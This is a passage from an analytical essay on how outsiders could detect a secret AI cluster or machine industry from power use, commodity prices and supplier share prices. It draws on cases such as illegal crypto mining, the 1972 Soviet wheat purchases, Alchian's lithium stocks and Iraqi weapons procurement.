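Scher and Thiergart doubt that electricity use would reveal a secret AI project. In their example, a government training a large model with 100,000 H100s in violation of a treaty could split the chips among 20 sites and connect them over long distances. Each site of 5,000 chips would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They suggest that splitting the chips might raise the cost by roughly 30 per cent, which a government could afford. About 500 data centres in the world already draw more than 10 MW, and at least 100 American naval reactors each generate tens of megawatts or more.

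Koopmanschap and Barten cite a range of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which they think is probably too low. Smelters, paper mills, chip fabs and large hospitals also draw that much power. A 1 MW site is comparable to a cold store or a large hotel, and millions of ordinary businesses draw 100 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten still think outsiders could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because satellites would show unusually large cooling equipment on a small building. If the owner tried to hide the site, they don't rule out that outsiders might miss even one ten times larger.

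These are reasons to count chips rather than rely on finding buildings, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. Their argument is weaker for a growing machine industry. If its power use doubled every year, a 6 MW site would need nearly 100 MW after four years, and few lawful uses would explain such fast growth. The industry could add small sites instead, but it would then have to move parts and materials between them.

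### Hidden cryptocurrency mining as a test

Bitcoin miners earn money by running specialised computers that compete to add entries to the currency's public ledger. Their machines run day and night, like an AI cluster, and some governments have spent years looking for them. Mining is a particularly good test of detection methods because researchers can use the ledger to estimate how much computing power is at work worldwide, even when they cannot find the miners.

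China cracked down on mining in May and June 2021 and formally banned it nationwide in September. Worldwide mining power roughly halved between May and early July. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance mapped miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to several mining pools, which combine miners' work. On its map, China's share fell from 44 per cent in May to zero in July and August, then rose to 22 per cent in September.

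The worldwide drop was about as large as China's earlier share, so most Chinese miners probably switched off in July. But nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining in a month. Many miners must have carried on or restarted behind foreign internet addresses, then later stopped using them. The Cambridge researchers also thought so. China's share was still 21 per cent in January 2022. World mining drew between 10 and 15 GW at the time, so miners in China were using about 2 to 3 GW, even though mining was illegal there and the state controls the main grid. That was less than a third of 1 per cent of China's electricity, but as much as 200 to 300 sites of 10 MW would use.

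To find miners, Inner Mongolia opened a telephone line for tip-offs. In Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, the telecommunications regulator looked for traffic to mining pools and reported about 4,500 internet addresses linked to mining that used 260,000 kWh a day, an average of 11 MW. The same amount in each of China's 31 provinces and regions would total about 340 MW, perhaps a sixth or less of what the Cambridge map implied. Miners told reporters that they had divided their machines among several places and bought power directly from small hydroelectric stations, so the grid company never saw it. In late 2025, four years after the ban, the data firm Hashrate Index still put China's share of world mining at about 14 per cent.

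In Malaysia mining is legal, but many miners steal their electricity by connecting cables ahead of the meter. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, can detect this by subtraction:

stolen energy = energy sent out − energy billed − normal losses in the wires

This works only close to the theft. Suppose a line carries 10 MW and its normal losses are known to within 1 per cent of that load, or 100 kW. A shop with 15 mining machines takes 50 kW, which is too little to detect. On the small transformer that serves the shop's street, carrying perhaps 500 kW, the error is 5 kW, a tenth of the theft. Tenaga has therefore been installing meters at local substations. It also keeps a database of suspect tenants and landlords, and teams have used drones with heat cameras and followed up neighbours' complaints about noise.

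Malaysia's energy ministry said in November 2025 that the utility had found 13,827 premises stealing power for cryptocurrency mining since 2020 and had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion). At a rough commercial price of half a ringgit per kWh, that is about 9 TWh, or 180 MW on average. The theft averages about 660,000 kWh per premises, which a 50 kW operation would use in a year and a half. These miners therefore typically ran for a long time before being found, and the number never found is unknown. Catching them did not obviously deter others, since the utility's recorded cases rose from 610 in 2018 to nearly 2,400 in 2024.

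Hidden AI clusters would be easier to find than miners in one respect. Mining machines don't need to communicate with each other, so a miner can scatter them among shops with almost no loss of efficiency, while an AI cluster becomes less efficient when its owner splits it up. In other respects AI clusters would be harder to find. A mining machine has to keep contacting a pool over the internet, which is how Jiangsu found its miners, but Koopmanschap and Barten think the owner of an AI cluster could cut it off from outside networks altogether. Malaysia's miners also stole electricity, and a hidden industry that paid its bills would leave no gap between power supplied and power billed for a utility to find.

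A government may know little even about cryptocurrency miners who pay for their electricity. In early 2024, the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. Most had no particular reason to hide, but the agency could say only that mining probably used between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of the country's electricity.

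## Reading commodity prices and suppliers' share prices

Commodity prices such as copper's are public, so an analyst can check them even if chip makers, power companies and customs offices refuse to share their records. A hidden buyer that gives a false name and address still adds to demand, so its purchases should push the price up. How much the price rises depends on how easily producers can make more and other users can manage with less.

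### The price effect of hidden demand

Elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by one per cent. Suppose a hidden programme starts buying a share s of the world's yearly output of a metal, and the price rises by a fraction x. Producers then make about εs·x more, where εs is the elasticity of supply, and other users buy about εd·x less, where εd is the elasticity of demand, taken as a positive number. Together these changes have to free up the metal that the programme takes, so

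x = s / (εs + εd)

If the supply elasticity is 0.1 and the demand elasticity 0.2, hidden buying of 1 per cent of world output raises the price by 3.3 per cent. A third of the metal comes from extra production and the rest from other users buying less.

The formula is an approximation for small changes. For a buyer who takes 10 per cent of the market, it gives a price rise of 33 per cent, while the full equation with constant elasticities gives 40 per cent.

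Prices also move for many other reasons. If a price normally changes by σ from one year to the next (σ is the standard deviation), a rise of 2σ is large enough to be unusual. The share of the market that a hidden buyer must take to cause such a rise is

s* = 2σ(εs + εd)

With the same elasticities and yearly swings of 20 per cent, s* is 12 per cent, or 10 per cent using the full equation. The table applies the simpler formula to five materials. The outputs are round figures for the mid-2020s. The elasticities are meant to describe responses within about a year. Economists' estimates for copper and aluminium vary widely with the method, and the values for magnets and gallium are guesses.

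| Material | World output a year | εs + εd | Yearly price swing | Share needed | Tonnes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude steel | 1.9 billion tonnes | 0.6 | 25% | 30% | 570 million |
| Refined copper | 27 million tonnes | 0.3 | 20% | 12% | 3.2 million |
| Primary aluminium | 73 million tonnes | 0.4 | 20% | 16% | 12 million |
| Rare-earth magnets | 250,000 tonnes | 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 75,000 |
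| Gallium | 760 tonnes | 0.4 | 35% | 28% | 210 |

The hypothetical complex that makes 100,000 robots a year would not be detectable in any of these prices. Its 1,000 tonnes of copper would raise the copper price by about 0.01%, and its 300 tonnes of magnets would raise the magnet price by about 0.25%. The complex would have to grow 250-fold to produce a two-sigma signal in the magnet price, and more than 3,000-fold to produce one in the copper price. Halving the elasticities would only halve these thresholds, so even large errors in them would not make the method work.

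Gallium, a metal used in some chips and power electronics, has the lowest threshold in tonnes because so little is traded each year that one buyer can move the price. But prices in such thin markets are also usually noisy. China makes nearly all of the world's gallium, and after it began requiring export licences in 2023, the European price more than doubled while the Chinese price rose far less. An analyst who saw only the European price might have suspected a large secret buyer.

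An analyst can reduce the noise by comparing one metal with others. Copper and aluminium prices tend to rise and fall together with the world economy, so the analyst looks for a rise in copper that aluminium does not share. If the comparison removes 30 per cent of copper's normal swing, the threshold falls from 3.2 million tonnes to about 2.3 million.

Quantities also help distinguish extra demand, which raises both price and output, from a supply disruption such as a mine accident, which raises the price but cuts output. If the copper price rises by 10 per cent and production by 1 per cent, and other users have cut their purchases by 2 per cent, then new buyers are taking about 3 per cent of the previous output. Nobody measures other users' consumption accurately enough to reliably detect a small buyer this way.

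A slow-growing buyer is even harder to detect because producers and merchants can sell from their stocks before anyone has to cut back. Supply and demand also become more elastic over time, as companies open new mines and customers redesign their products. If the sum of the two elasticities reaches 1.0 after several years, a buyer taking 12 per cent of the copper market raises the price by 12 per cent rather than 40.

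### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

The Soviet Union tested this on a large scale in the summer of 1972. Drought had left much of its winter wheat without the usual snow cover, and a cold snap in January may have frozen up to 30 per cent of it.

Fialka, a reporter for the Washington Star, describes how two Soviet teams arrived in Washington at the end of June. One negotiated openly with the American government over credit, and the resulting agreement of 8 July committed the Soviet Union to buying at least $200 million of American grain in the first year. The other team, from the Soviet grain-trading agency Exportkhleb, telephoned four of the world's largest grain companies from a hotel suite and met each of them separately. When the chief trader at Cargill, one of the four, brought up wheat, the Soviet buyers changed the subject back to corn.

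Six companies had sold Exportkhleb 428 million bushels of wheat for about $700 million by the end of August, according to the General Accounting Office's 1974 report *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*. That is about 11.7 million tonnes, or roughly 3.4 per cent of a world crop of some 345 million tonnes. With elasticities of 0.1 and 0.2, the formula predicts a price rise of about 11 per cent.

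The best check on this prediction is the price of wheat futures, which are contracts to deliver wheat at a later date. According to *The Russian Wheat Deal* (Luttrell, 1973), the price of wheat for delivery in May 1973 rose 18 per cent as news of the sales spread, from $1.85 a bushel on 15 August 1972 to $2.18 a month later. Reports of poor harvests also reached traders in those weeks, so the formula's prediction was about as accurate as one could hope.

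As a warning, however, the price was useless, since the Soviet buyers had nearly finished before it moved. There were several reasons:

- **The sellers did not yet have the wheat.** The contracts had fixed prices and called for later delivery. GAO found that the exporters did not hold unusually large stocks when they signed, and that they then had to buy at rising prices. The pressure on the price therefore came when the exporters bought, not when they sold.
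- **Each company knew only its own sale.** Fialka writes that the news broke in August, after a trade publication received strange telephone calls from a "John Smith", who claimed to belong to a British intelligence unit.
- **There seemed to be plenty of wheat.** Luttrell puts American supplies for the year at 2,417 million bushels, against average yearly use of 1,516 million. The whole Soviet purchase would have fitted into the 900 million bushels left over.
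- **The government helped to hide the shortage.** According to Fialka, the Department of Agriculture suppressed two reports on the Soviet crop failures that it had prepared in July and August.

The Soviet Union paid an average of $1.61 a bushel for the wheat whose price GAO could check. At $2.18, the futures price in mid-September, the whole purchase would have cost about $240 million more. The comparison mixes grades and places of delivery, but it shows why a large buyer tries to finish before prices rise in response.

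GAO's figures also suggest that the exporters were surprised. The five companies that opened their books reported results on the main class of wheat ranging from a profit of 2 cents a bushel to a loss of 1.9 cents. Companies that knew how much the Soviet Union intended to buy would presumably have stocked up first. The sixth company refused access, and GAO could not be sure it had seen every affiliate's accounts.

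Prices then rose far more than the purchase could explain. By August 1973 wheat cost $4.45 a bushel, up 195 per cent from $1.51 a year earlier. Working backwards from that rise with the full equation would have implied that the hidden buyer had taken 31 per cent of the world's wheat, about nine times the true amount. Luttrell lists the other causes: bad weather in other countries, a collapse in Peru's output of fish meal (which farmers feed to animals), a weaker dollar, rapid growth in the money supply and a poor American harvest season in the autumn of 1972. Corn rose 133 per cent and soybeans 168 per cent that year. The price of wheat relative to corn rose only about 26 per cent, which is much closer to the prediction, though the Soviet buyers had also bought other grain and farmers can feed animals either wheat or corn.

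The export subsidy and exporters' reports were better signals than the price. The government paid exporters a subsidy meant to cover the gap between the domestic wheat price and a lower export price, and published the rate every day. It budgeted $67 million for the year and paid $316 million. Exporters were also supposed to report their holdings and futures contracts to the Commodity Exchange Authority, which oversaw futures trading. GAO concluded that these reports could have alerted the officials in charge of the subsidy if anyone had enforced the rules and passed the reports on.

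In September 1973 the US government began requiring exporters to report their foreign sales every week. *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues*, a later GAO review, found that the system had not worked as an early warning, partly because it did not cover prospective sales. American record-keeping rules have the same gap, because they let a seller discard an enquiry it has turned down.

### What the AI build-out did to prices

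Companies are building AI data centres openly, so analysts can use their purchases to test how clearly a known large buyer shows up in prices. The prices below run to the end of 2025, and the tonnages are rough estimates.

**Power capacity** prices rose most. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 eastern American states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that set what power plants are paid to be available when demand is highest. The price for most of the region was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year from June 2024 and $270 for the next year. In the two auctions after that, it reached the maximum the rules allowed, around $330. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the results of the $270 auction without data centres and attributed $9.3 billion of its $14.7 billion cost to them. Most of the remainder came from plant closures and stricter rules on how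 much gas plants count towards winter supply.

A few per cent of extra demand is enough to raise the capacity price ninefold, because supply and demand barely respond to price in the short run. Nobody can build a power plant within a year or two, and the operator's rules require it to buy a nearly fixed amount of capacity whatever the price. The ninefold rise therefore does not mean that data centres took most of the region's power. A hidden industry connected to such a grid would also raise the price, but an analyst could not separate its effect from that of the data centres.

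Samsung's contract price for a common 32-gigabyte server **memory module** rose from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November. Using the full equation and elasticities of 0.1 and 0.2 again, this 60 per cent rise corresponds to extra demand of about 14 per cent. AI caused much of the increase, because the high-bandwidth memory used with AI processors takes roughly three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. But manufacturers had also cut investment after prices collapsed in 2023, and customers who feared a shortage ordered more than they needed. The formula cannot distinguish chips that buyers use from chips they stockpile.

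**Copper** rose by about 40 per cent during 2025, from around $8,800 to $12,500 a tonne. By a rough estimate, AI played only a small role, though many commentators mentioned it. A data centre uses roughly 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, so if the world added 12 gigawatts that year, this took 360,000 tonnes. Perhaps half of that was an increase over 2024, and only the increase can explain a change in price.

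| Cause in 2025 | Copper, tonnes | Share of output | Predicted price rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in data-centre building | 180,000 | 0.7% | 2% |
| Accidents at mines in Indonesia, Congo and Chile | 500,000 | 1.9% | 6% |
| Stockpiling in the United States before expected tariffs | 600,000 | 2.2% | 7% |

These causes explain about 16 of the 40 points. A weaker dollar and investors' bets on future shortages probably explain some of the rest, and some may be error in the elasticities. If a secret industry had bought as much extra copper as the AI companies did, analysts couldn't have detected its 2 per cent effect, because they still can't fully separate the other causes.

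Based on the three markets, it seems more useful to look for goods whose makers are already working at full capacity than for goods with a large total tonnage. Makers of precision speed reducers might be at full capacity in a year when robot makers are expanding, but most reducers are sold under private contracts, so there is no daily price to watch.

### Alchian and the lithium shares

A supplier's share price can move before the price of its product because investors pay for expected future profits. The best-known attempt to use this early signal concerned the hydrogen bomb.

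Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He and his colleagues wanted to know which metal was essential to the new bomb, but the physicists would not tell them. Alchian used a government yearbook to identify the companies that made the candidates, which he later remembered as lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He then followed their share prices. One stock, the Lithium Corporation of America, rose sharply. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", which RAND told him to withdraw and which no longer exists.

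Alchian was right that the metal was lithium. In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated its first bomb fuelled by solid lithium deuteride. But Alchian misremembered the share price, recalling a rise from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, collected the prices from old issues of the Wall Street Journal.

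| Date | Lithium Corporation share price |
| --- | --- |
| 2 January 1953 | $5.25 |
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 |
| End of November 1953 | about $5.90 |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.125 |
| 26 February 1954, last trading day before the test | $8.875 |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.125 |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 |

(The November figure is calculated from the monthly returns that Newhard reports.)

The price did rise by more than two-thirds between mid-September and the end of November 1953, but most of that rise only returned it to its January level, and it ended the year slightly lower than it began. It did not come close to $13 until three weeks after the test, by which time it was 48 per cent above its level just before the test. Alchian also recalled that the price stabilised after the test, but it had more than tripled by the end of the year.

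The simplest explanation is that Alchian remembered the events as taking fewer months than they did. He may have noticed the modest autumn rise and written the memorandum in January 1954, as he remembered, while the price was rising 49 per cent in a single month. The $13 would then be a later price that he mistakenly remembered as part of the story. Or he may have written the memorandum in the spring and identified the bomb's fuel only after the test, which is less impressive than predicting it. Newhard assumed that the memorandum was about this test, and nobody can settle the question without the document.

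### Had the secret already leaked?

The idea that lithium might be in the bomb was public before the shares moved. In 1952 Popular Science said that lithium might be called "the H Bomb metal" because it is a source of tritium, a form of hydrogen that the bomb was expected to need. It added, as pure speculation, that lithium itself might go into the bomb. On 28 January 1954, a month before the test, the Wall Street Journal reported that lithium was the key to a new secret hydrogen bomb that was simpler, cheaper and easier to transport, and named the three companies that produced the metal. An investor who read this did not need secret information to buy shares in the Lithium Corporation.

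Newhard points out that the public did not know what was in the bomb tested on 1 March, and that even scientists doubted how well lithium would work. The press did not report that the test had involved a hydrogen bomb until 14 March, when the shares were already up by about a fifth. The rise could have come from a leak, or from investors who had read the January article and expected the government to buy more lithium whatever the test involved.

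Investors also had reason to buy because the company's earnings were rising. On 30 November 1953 it reported earnings of 26 cents a share for the first nine months of the year, up from 3 cents a year earlier. Part of the growth may have come from the bomb programme, since the Atomic Energy Commission had agreed to start producing lithium for the bomb in June 1951, but demand for greases and ceramics was rising too. Newhard lists 22 Wall Street Journal articles that mention lithium in these two years, and most are about expanding producers.

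The price of lithium itself gave no useful signal. It was $2,380 a tonne in 1952, $1,870 in 1953 and $2,200 in 1954, although American production more than doubled, from 505 tonnes in 1952 to 1,140 in 1954. Producers were building new mines and plants fast enough to meet the extra demand, so the supply elasticity in the formula was high and the large buyer hardly moved the price. The shares rose because investors expected the same expansion to raise profits.

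### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested whether Alchian could have known at the end of 1953 that the rise was more than luck. The method, called an event study, has three steps:

1. Estimate how the share normally behaves, here from its returns between January and July 1953.
2. Subtract the normal return from the actual return in each later week, which leaves the abnormal return.
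3. Add up the abnormal returns and compare the total with what chance would produce.

If weekly returns have a standard deviation of σ, the total return over n weeks has a standard deviation of σ√n. Lithium Corporation's σ was about 4.4 per cent, which gives 17 per cent over the 15 weeks from the start of August to mid-November. The shares' return over that period therefore had to exceed its normal level by about 34 percentage points, or two standard deviations, to count as significant.

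The total was only just significant from mid-November into mid-December, except for a dip around the end of November. The result is also fragile. When Struby ended the "normal" period in June instead of July, the weekly result passed only a weaker test. When he adjusted for movements in the whole stock market, only one week was still significant, though the daily data held up better.

The choice of normal period also favours Alchian's conclusion. The shares lost roughly a fifth of their value between January and July, or about 0.7 per cent a week. A model based on those months projects the same decline forward, so even a flat price over 15 weeks counts as an abnormal return of 10 percentage points.

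Struby's most damaging check was to add April to December 1954 to the normal period. Nearly all the abnormal returns before the end of March 1954 then became insignificant. The check is probably too strict, as Struby partly concedes. The shares were soaring in those later months, perhaps because of the bomb tests, so including them treats a boom as normal. In December 1953, Alchian could not have known which normal period was right.

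His inference worked because the list of candidates was short. If each company had a 5 per cent chance of an unusual rise for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least one false alarm among four was about 19 per cent. Among 500 companies, there would have been about 25 false alarms. It also helped that the company was small enough for one government contract to transform it. In late 1953 it earned $53,448 in a quarter, or 10 cents a share, which implies about 530,000 shares and a market value of less than $3 million. Newhard left out the chemical company DuPont, which made plutonium, because it was too large and diversified for one product to affect its share price noticeably.

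Another reason Alchian's share-price method would not have worked for most of the American grain companies in 1972 is that, as Fialka notes, they were privately owned and had no shares on any stock exchange.

### Arms makers and embargoes

Economists have since used share prices to look for secret sales. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, studied 153 arms companies and eight countries under UN arms embargoes between 1990 and 2005, including Angola, Liberia and Yugoslavia. They reasoned that when fighting suddenly gets worse, shares in a company obeying the embargo should fall slightly because the embargo will last longer, while shares in a company breaking it should rise because its customers need more weapons.

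They found 18 sudden events during the embargoes that clearly made a conflict better or worse. To check that an event was a surprise, they usually required the daily number of news stories on the day of the event and the day after to be at least twice the average of the four days before. They then measured each company's abnormal return over three days. They couldn't observe which companies were breaking embargoes, so they compared companies based in countries with low and high corruption.

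After an event that worsened a conflict, companies in low-corruption countries lost about 0.4 per cent and those in high-corruption countries gained more than 1 per cent. The same pattern appeared in 13 or 14 of the 18 events, so it was not due to any single event. The effect was stronger for small companies, for which one illegal contract would matter more.

Several checks make the average result fairly convincing. If it arose, for instance, because war in one region helps companies that make cheap weapons, and these companies are more common in corrupt countries, the same companies should also have gained from fighting in countries that were not under an embargo. They did not. DellaVigna and La Ferrara also found no effect in other industries, or on other dates in the 200 days before and after each event.

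The method works much less well for identifying an individual company. Suppose a share's three-day return has a standard deviation of 4 per cent. A gain of 1 per cent is then a quarter of a standard deviation, too small to detect in one company after one event. Across 64 independent cases, the standard deviation of the average return falls to half a per cent, so an average gain of 1 per cent is two standard deviations. DellaVigna and La Ferrara therefore needed many companies and events to detect an effect.

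DellaVigna and La Ferrara looked for individual suspects by searching for companies that reacted in the right direction to several events in the same conflict. They found 23 such chains, involving 19 companies. Some of these must be due to chance. If each company had a 5 per cent chance of a suitable reaction to any one event, and every conflict had two events, luck alone would produce about three chains. With three events per conflict, and at least two reactions counting as a chain, it would produce about nine. They recommend using the chains only to choose whom to investigate, which seems right. Companies whose names appeared more often alongside the word "embargo" on the internet had more suspected violations, but this is weak confirmation because investors also read the internet.

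The study also relies on an assumption it cannot test, that some investors know about the illegal sales. It cannot distinguish a company that ships weapons to a war zone from one that sells them to a middleman who does.

### Shares in the suppliers of a machine industry

Alchian's method needs a small listed supplier that depends on one product. The reducer maker Harmonic Drive Systems is a reasonable match, with yearly sales somewhat under $400 million. The hypothetical complex needs 600,000 reducers a year, which would cost $180 million at a guessed price of $300 each, though the price would vary a lot with size and precision. An order for all of them would increase the company's sales by nearly half. Investors would see that in its quarterly results, and some might hear about it earlier from employees or steel suppliers. Nabtesco is several times bigger and also makes train brakes and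 automatic doors, so the same order would affect it less.

An analyst would first have to rule out the open robot industry as an explanation. Investors have already bid up the shares of several reducer makers in the hope that humanoid robots will sell in large numbers, and these shares swing with robot companies' announcements, which makes them a poor indicator of hidden growth. Comparing a company's reported sales with the orders of its known customers is more informative. If a reducer maker's sales rose by half while those customers bought no more than before, the unexplained sales would be worth asking about, even if the share price had not moved.

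The buyer can also avoid relying on a small listed company by splitting its orders among several manufacturers, buying from private firms, or buying the supplier and taking it off the stock exchange. But an unknown investor's takeover of a small gear maker would leave a public record, and might be easier to notice than a rise of a few per cent in the price of copper.

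## Testing a suspicion against innocent explanations

Unexplained sales may point to a secret programme, but the cause is more often a stockpile, a new customer or a clerk's mistake. In the Bitterfeld case, the British surveyed the ordinary uses of calcium to make sure the metal was not a false lead. Other investigators skipped that step or did it badly, and either saw programmes that did not exist or missed real ones.

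### Thorium for toothpaste

In the autumn of 1944 an Allied team called Alsos was following the armies across Europe to find out how far German atomic research had got. It learned that Auergesellschaft, which made uranium metal for the German project, had taken over a French company called Terres-Rares and shipped its large stock of thorium to Germany. Thorium can fuel a bomb only after a reactor has turned it into a kind of uranium, so anyone collecting it might already have a reactor or expect one soon.

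ORAU's *Alsos and the Nazi Thorium* (1996), adapted from a book by Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific leader, describes how the evidence then seemed to grow more alarming. The Allies captured an Auer chemist named Petersen near the German border, where he was looking for missing railway wagons of thorium. Papers in his suitcase showed he had recently visited Hechingen, a town rumoured to be a centre of atomic research. He said he had been visiting his mother, who did live there, but Hechingen also had an atomic laboratory, with an experimental reactor in a cave nearby.

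The thorium was for toothpaste. Auer expected to lose its wartime business and planned to move into cosmetics, and it already had a patent for adding thorium to toothpaste. Goudsmit wrote that American advertising had impressed the company, according to Atlas Obscura's *Raw thorium. Good for your teeth or fuel for Hitler's bombs?*

The toothpaste explanation was more plausible than it sounds. ORAU's *Doramad Radioactive Toothpaste (ca. 1940-1945)* shows a tube that Auer made during the war, so the company was already selling a product that gave it an innocent use for thorium. Physics Today's *Radioactive toothpaste and reversed helicity* says that Auer got its thorium from Indian monazite sand, which it imported mainly for other elements. Alsos was right to suspect Auer of working on uranium, but that suspicion made every other purchase by the company look nuclear too.

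A sensible explanation can also be false. Boureston and Russell's *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation* describes how the German company H+H Metalform contracted in the late 1980s to supply Iraq with nine flow-forming machines, which shape metal tubes, at $1 million to $2 million each. H+H told the German export office that its machines were for making products such as gas cylinders and lamp-posts, and nearly always got its permits. Iraq used them to make rocket and missile parts. An official could have asked how many lamp-posts nine such machines would make and who would buy them, but would have had more trouble discovering that an Iraqi state company had secretly bought half of H+H.

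### Iraq's home-made calutrons

Iraq's purchases from H+H at least left licence applications. Its main enrichment effort left very little that an outsider would have noticed.

That effort used calutrons, machines that send electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, follow a slightly tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but soon replaced them because they took huge amounts of electricity and labour. It later published much of the design. In the 1980s Western analysts didn't expect anyone to return to the method, so they watched for the goods that reactors and centrifuges need.

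A calutron needs iron magnets, copper coils, vacuum tanks, pumps and power supplies. Iraqi engineers made many of the parts themselves. They reportedly ordered large iron pieces for the magnets from a European steelmaker that did not know their purpose. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no list of dual-use goods until 1992. A few thousand tonnes of iron and copper would also not have stood out in the imports of an oil state at war.

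In November 1990 American intelligence judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s, partly because it had found no coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of early 1991 an Iraqi defector told the Americans about Iraq's calutrons. That June, inspectors led by David Kay photographed trucks carrying the calutron magnets away while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

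Electricity data might have revealed Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya earlier. The plant had no obvious power supply because its cables ran underground from a substation of about 150 MW several kilometres away. Subtracting metered use from the power supplied, as Malaysia's utility does to find cryptocurrency miners, would have shown a large gap at the substation, but nobody outside Iraq had the meter readings.

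### The aluminium tubes

After 1991, American analysts were afraid of underestimating Iraq again. This probably contributed to their mistake about the aluminium tubes.

In 2000 Iraq's military industry asked a Baghdad trader for 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6, at about $15 each. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright 2003) traces the order through a Jordanian trading company and an Australian supplier to a Chinese factory. Jordan seized the first 2,000 or so tubes in 2001, and the CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. The suspicion was reasonable because the Khan network bought tubes of the same alloy for that purpose.

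The Jordanian company that bought the tubes also lied about their use. It said a Canadian firm would turn them into flanges and pulleys for cars, and the supplier received a confirming letter from Canada signed "Bob Abraham". When Albright telephoned Abraham in 2003, he learned that Abraham was Bashir Ibrahim, who owned the Jordanian company. But the lie was weak evidence of a nuclear purpose. UN sanctions banned Iraq from importing such tubes for any use without permission, so there was the same reason to lie whether they were for rockets or centrifuges.

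Iraq had already told inspectors in the 1990s that it had 160,000 tubes of exactly this alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness for its 81 mm rockets. By 1998 about 50,000 were left, so a new order was predictable. The centrifuge figures in the table are for the Zippe type, an early design with an aluminium rotor.

| Feature | Tubes ordered | Iraqi 81 mm rocket | Zippe-type rotor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
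| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 58 to 100 mm in published designs |
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | Under about 400 mm at this diameter |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 0.3 to about 1 mm |
| Surface | Anodised | Anodising protects against corrosion | Uncoated |

The CIA's analysts also compared the tubes with an older American design, the Beams centrifuge, which had thicker walls. But no one had ever produced much enriched uranium with Beams machines, and Iraq had abandoned its own version in 1989 for much better designs.

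Several other checks counted against centrifuges:

- **Wasted features.** To make a Zippe-type rotor, Iraq would have had to cut the wall from 3.3 mm to about 1 mm, removing some 70 per cent of the metal. It would also have removed the coating and made many of the tight dimensions in the order pointless.
- **Missing companions.** The CIA thought Iraq would need 25,000 of these centrifuges to make enough uranium for two bombs a year. These would also have needed 50,000 bearings, 25,000 outer casings and 50,000 end caps. Nobody detected such purchases, although the tube buyers had searched for suppliers openly on the internet.
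- **Quantity.** Each tube was long enough for two rotors, so 60,000 tubes would have made 120,000, nearly five times what the CIA thought Iraq needed.
- **Price.** The official American estimate of October 2002 treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority. An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a similar tube with looser tolerances.

The best argument that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges was that their tolerances looked too tight for a simple rocket. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, engineers outside the CIA replied that inexperienced designers copying a foreign rocket might well ask for more precision than they needed. Iraq had copied an Italian rocket, the Medusa. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, but the agency decided it did not need them because it already believed the tubes were for centrifuges.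 The US Army's rocket experts, who supported the CIA's view, did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that rockets were the best explanation and found no sign of a centrifuge with an 81 mm rotor. Kay, its first head, had told the BBC in September 2002 that the tubes meant Iraq was "going for a large scale program". The group heard that engineers had tightened the specifications partly to make the rockets more accurate and partly because they feared blame from their superiors. It also found some evidence that these reasons did not fully explain. Just before the war, for example, Iraq was accepting poorer home-made tubes for the same rockets, so it is unclear why it had asked for such good ones.

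### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

UN inspectors had earlier used purchases much more successfully against Iraq's biological weapons programme. Until mid-1995 Iraq insisted that it had done only a little military research on bacteria, with a staff of ten. The inspectors knew that in 1988 an Iraqi import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of complex growth medium, the nutrient mixture laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for testing hospital patients. The United Nations (1995) compared that claim with Iraq's own figures for hospital use.

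Hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the agency had bought almost 200 years' supply of a product that the manufacturer guaranteed for only four or five years. Even if hospitals had used ten times as much, they would have needed only 10 tonnes in five years. Trade figures for a single customs code often disagree by 40 per cent for innocent reasons, but hardly any recording error could explain an excess this large.

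The inspectors then tried to account for the medium. They found about 22 tonnes in storage, which left 17 missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed them and all the paperwork in 1991. If hospitals had used 200 kg from these drums every year from 1988 to 1994, that would explain only 1.4 tonnes. Several other facts contradicted Iraq's story:

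- The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. It spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy packs of 1 kg or less.
- The agency had bought only a few types, which did not include those that hospitals use most but were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria.
- Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but it bought more medium in 1989 and 1990.
- The health ministry kept buying small packs through its own import office. It bought a few kilograms of two types only months after the other agency had bought more than two tonnes of them.
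- Iraq did not send new supplies to the hospitals that had supposedly lost theirs, although it still had plenty.
- Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

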